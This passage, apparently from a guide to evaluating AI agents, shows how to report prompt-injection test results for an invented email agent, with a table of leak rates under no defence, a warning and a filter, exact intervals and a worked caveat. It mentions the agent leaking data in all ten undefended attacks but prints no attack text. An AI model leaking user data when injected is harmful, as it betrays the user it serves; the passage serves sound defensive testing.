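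If the company only needs to know that the filter leaks in fewer than one attack in five, it doesn't need those trials. Twenty trials without a leak already support that claim, provided the company chose the one-in-five threshold before the test.

### A model table for 0 of 20, 41 of 200 and 10 of 10

In this invented example, the evaluators test the email agent on 200 different attacks with a warning in its instructions as the only defence. They also test it with no defence on 10 of those attacks and with a filter on 20, choosing both sets at random.

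| | No defence | Warning | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, set beforehand | Show leaks in over 10% of attacks | Estimate the rate to within 7 points | Show leaks in under 1% of attacks |
| Leaks and scored trials | 10 of 10 | 41 of 200 | 0 of 20 |
| Observed rate | Withheld | 20.5% | Withheld |
| Exact 95% interval | 69.2% to 100% | 15.1% to 26.8% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Scenarios × runs of each | 10 × 1 | 200 × 1 | 20 × 1 |
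| Attempts per trial (k) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planned trials | 10 | 200 | 299 |
| Trials without a score | None | 3 timeouts, rerun after review | 1 timeout, excluded |
| Reason for stopping | Plan complete | Plan complete | Compute budget ran out |
| Results seen before stopping | No | No | No |
| Purpose met | Yes | Yes | No |

The smallest condition, with ten trials, is not under-sampled because even its lower limit of 69.2% is far above 10%. The filter is under-sampled even with 20 trials because its upper limit is far above 1%. The percentages, 100% and 0%, are omitted because they would suggest more precision than the trials provide.

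The table also needs a short caveat in plain words:

> The filter test ended after 20 scored trials out of 299 planned because the compute budget ran out, before anyone had looked at the results. No attack succeeded, but the true success rate could be as high as 16.8%, so the test does not show that the filter keeps leaks below 1%. One more trial timed out, and if it had ended in a leak, the upper limit would be 23.8%. The ten trials without a defence show that the agent is vulnerable, but not that the attack always works. All intervals apply only to attacks like those in the test.

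The filter's result is still useful for comparison. If the trials are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between 0 of 20 and 41 of 200. This is fairly good evidence that the filter leaks less often than the warning alone, even though their intervals overlap slightly, so the filter can rank above the warning in a list of defences. A rival filter with two leaks in 200 trials would be harder to rank, because 20 trials without a leak are too few to tell which filter is better.
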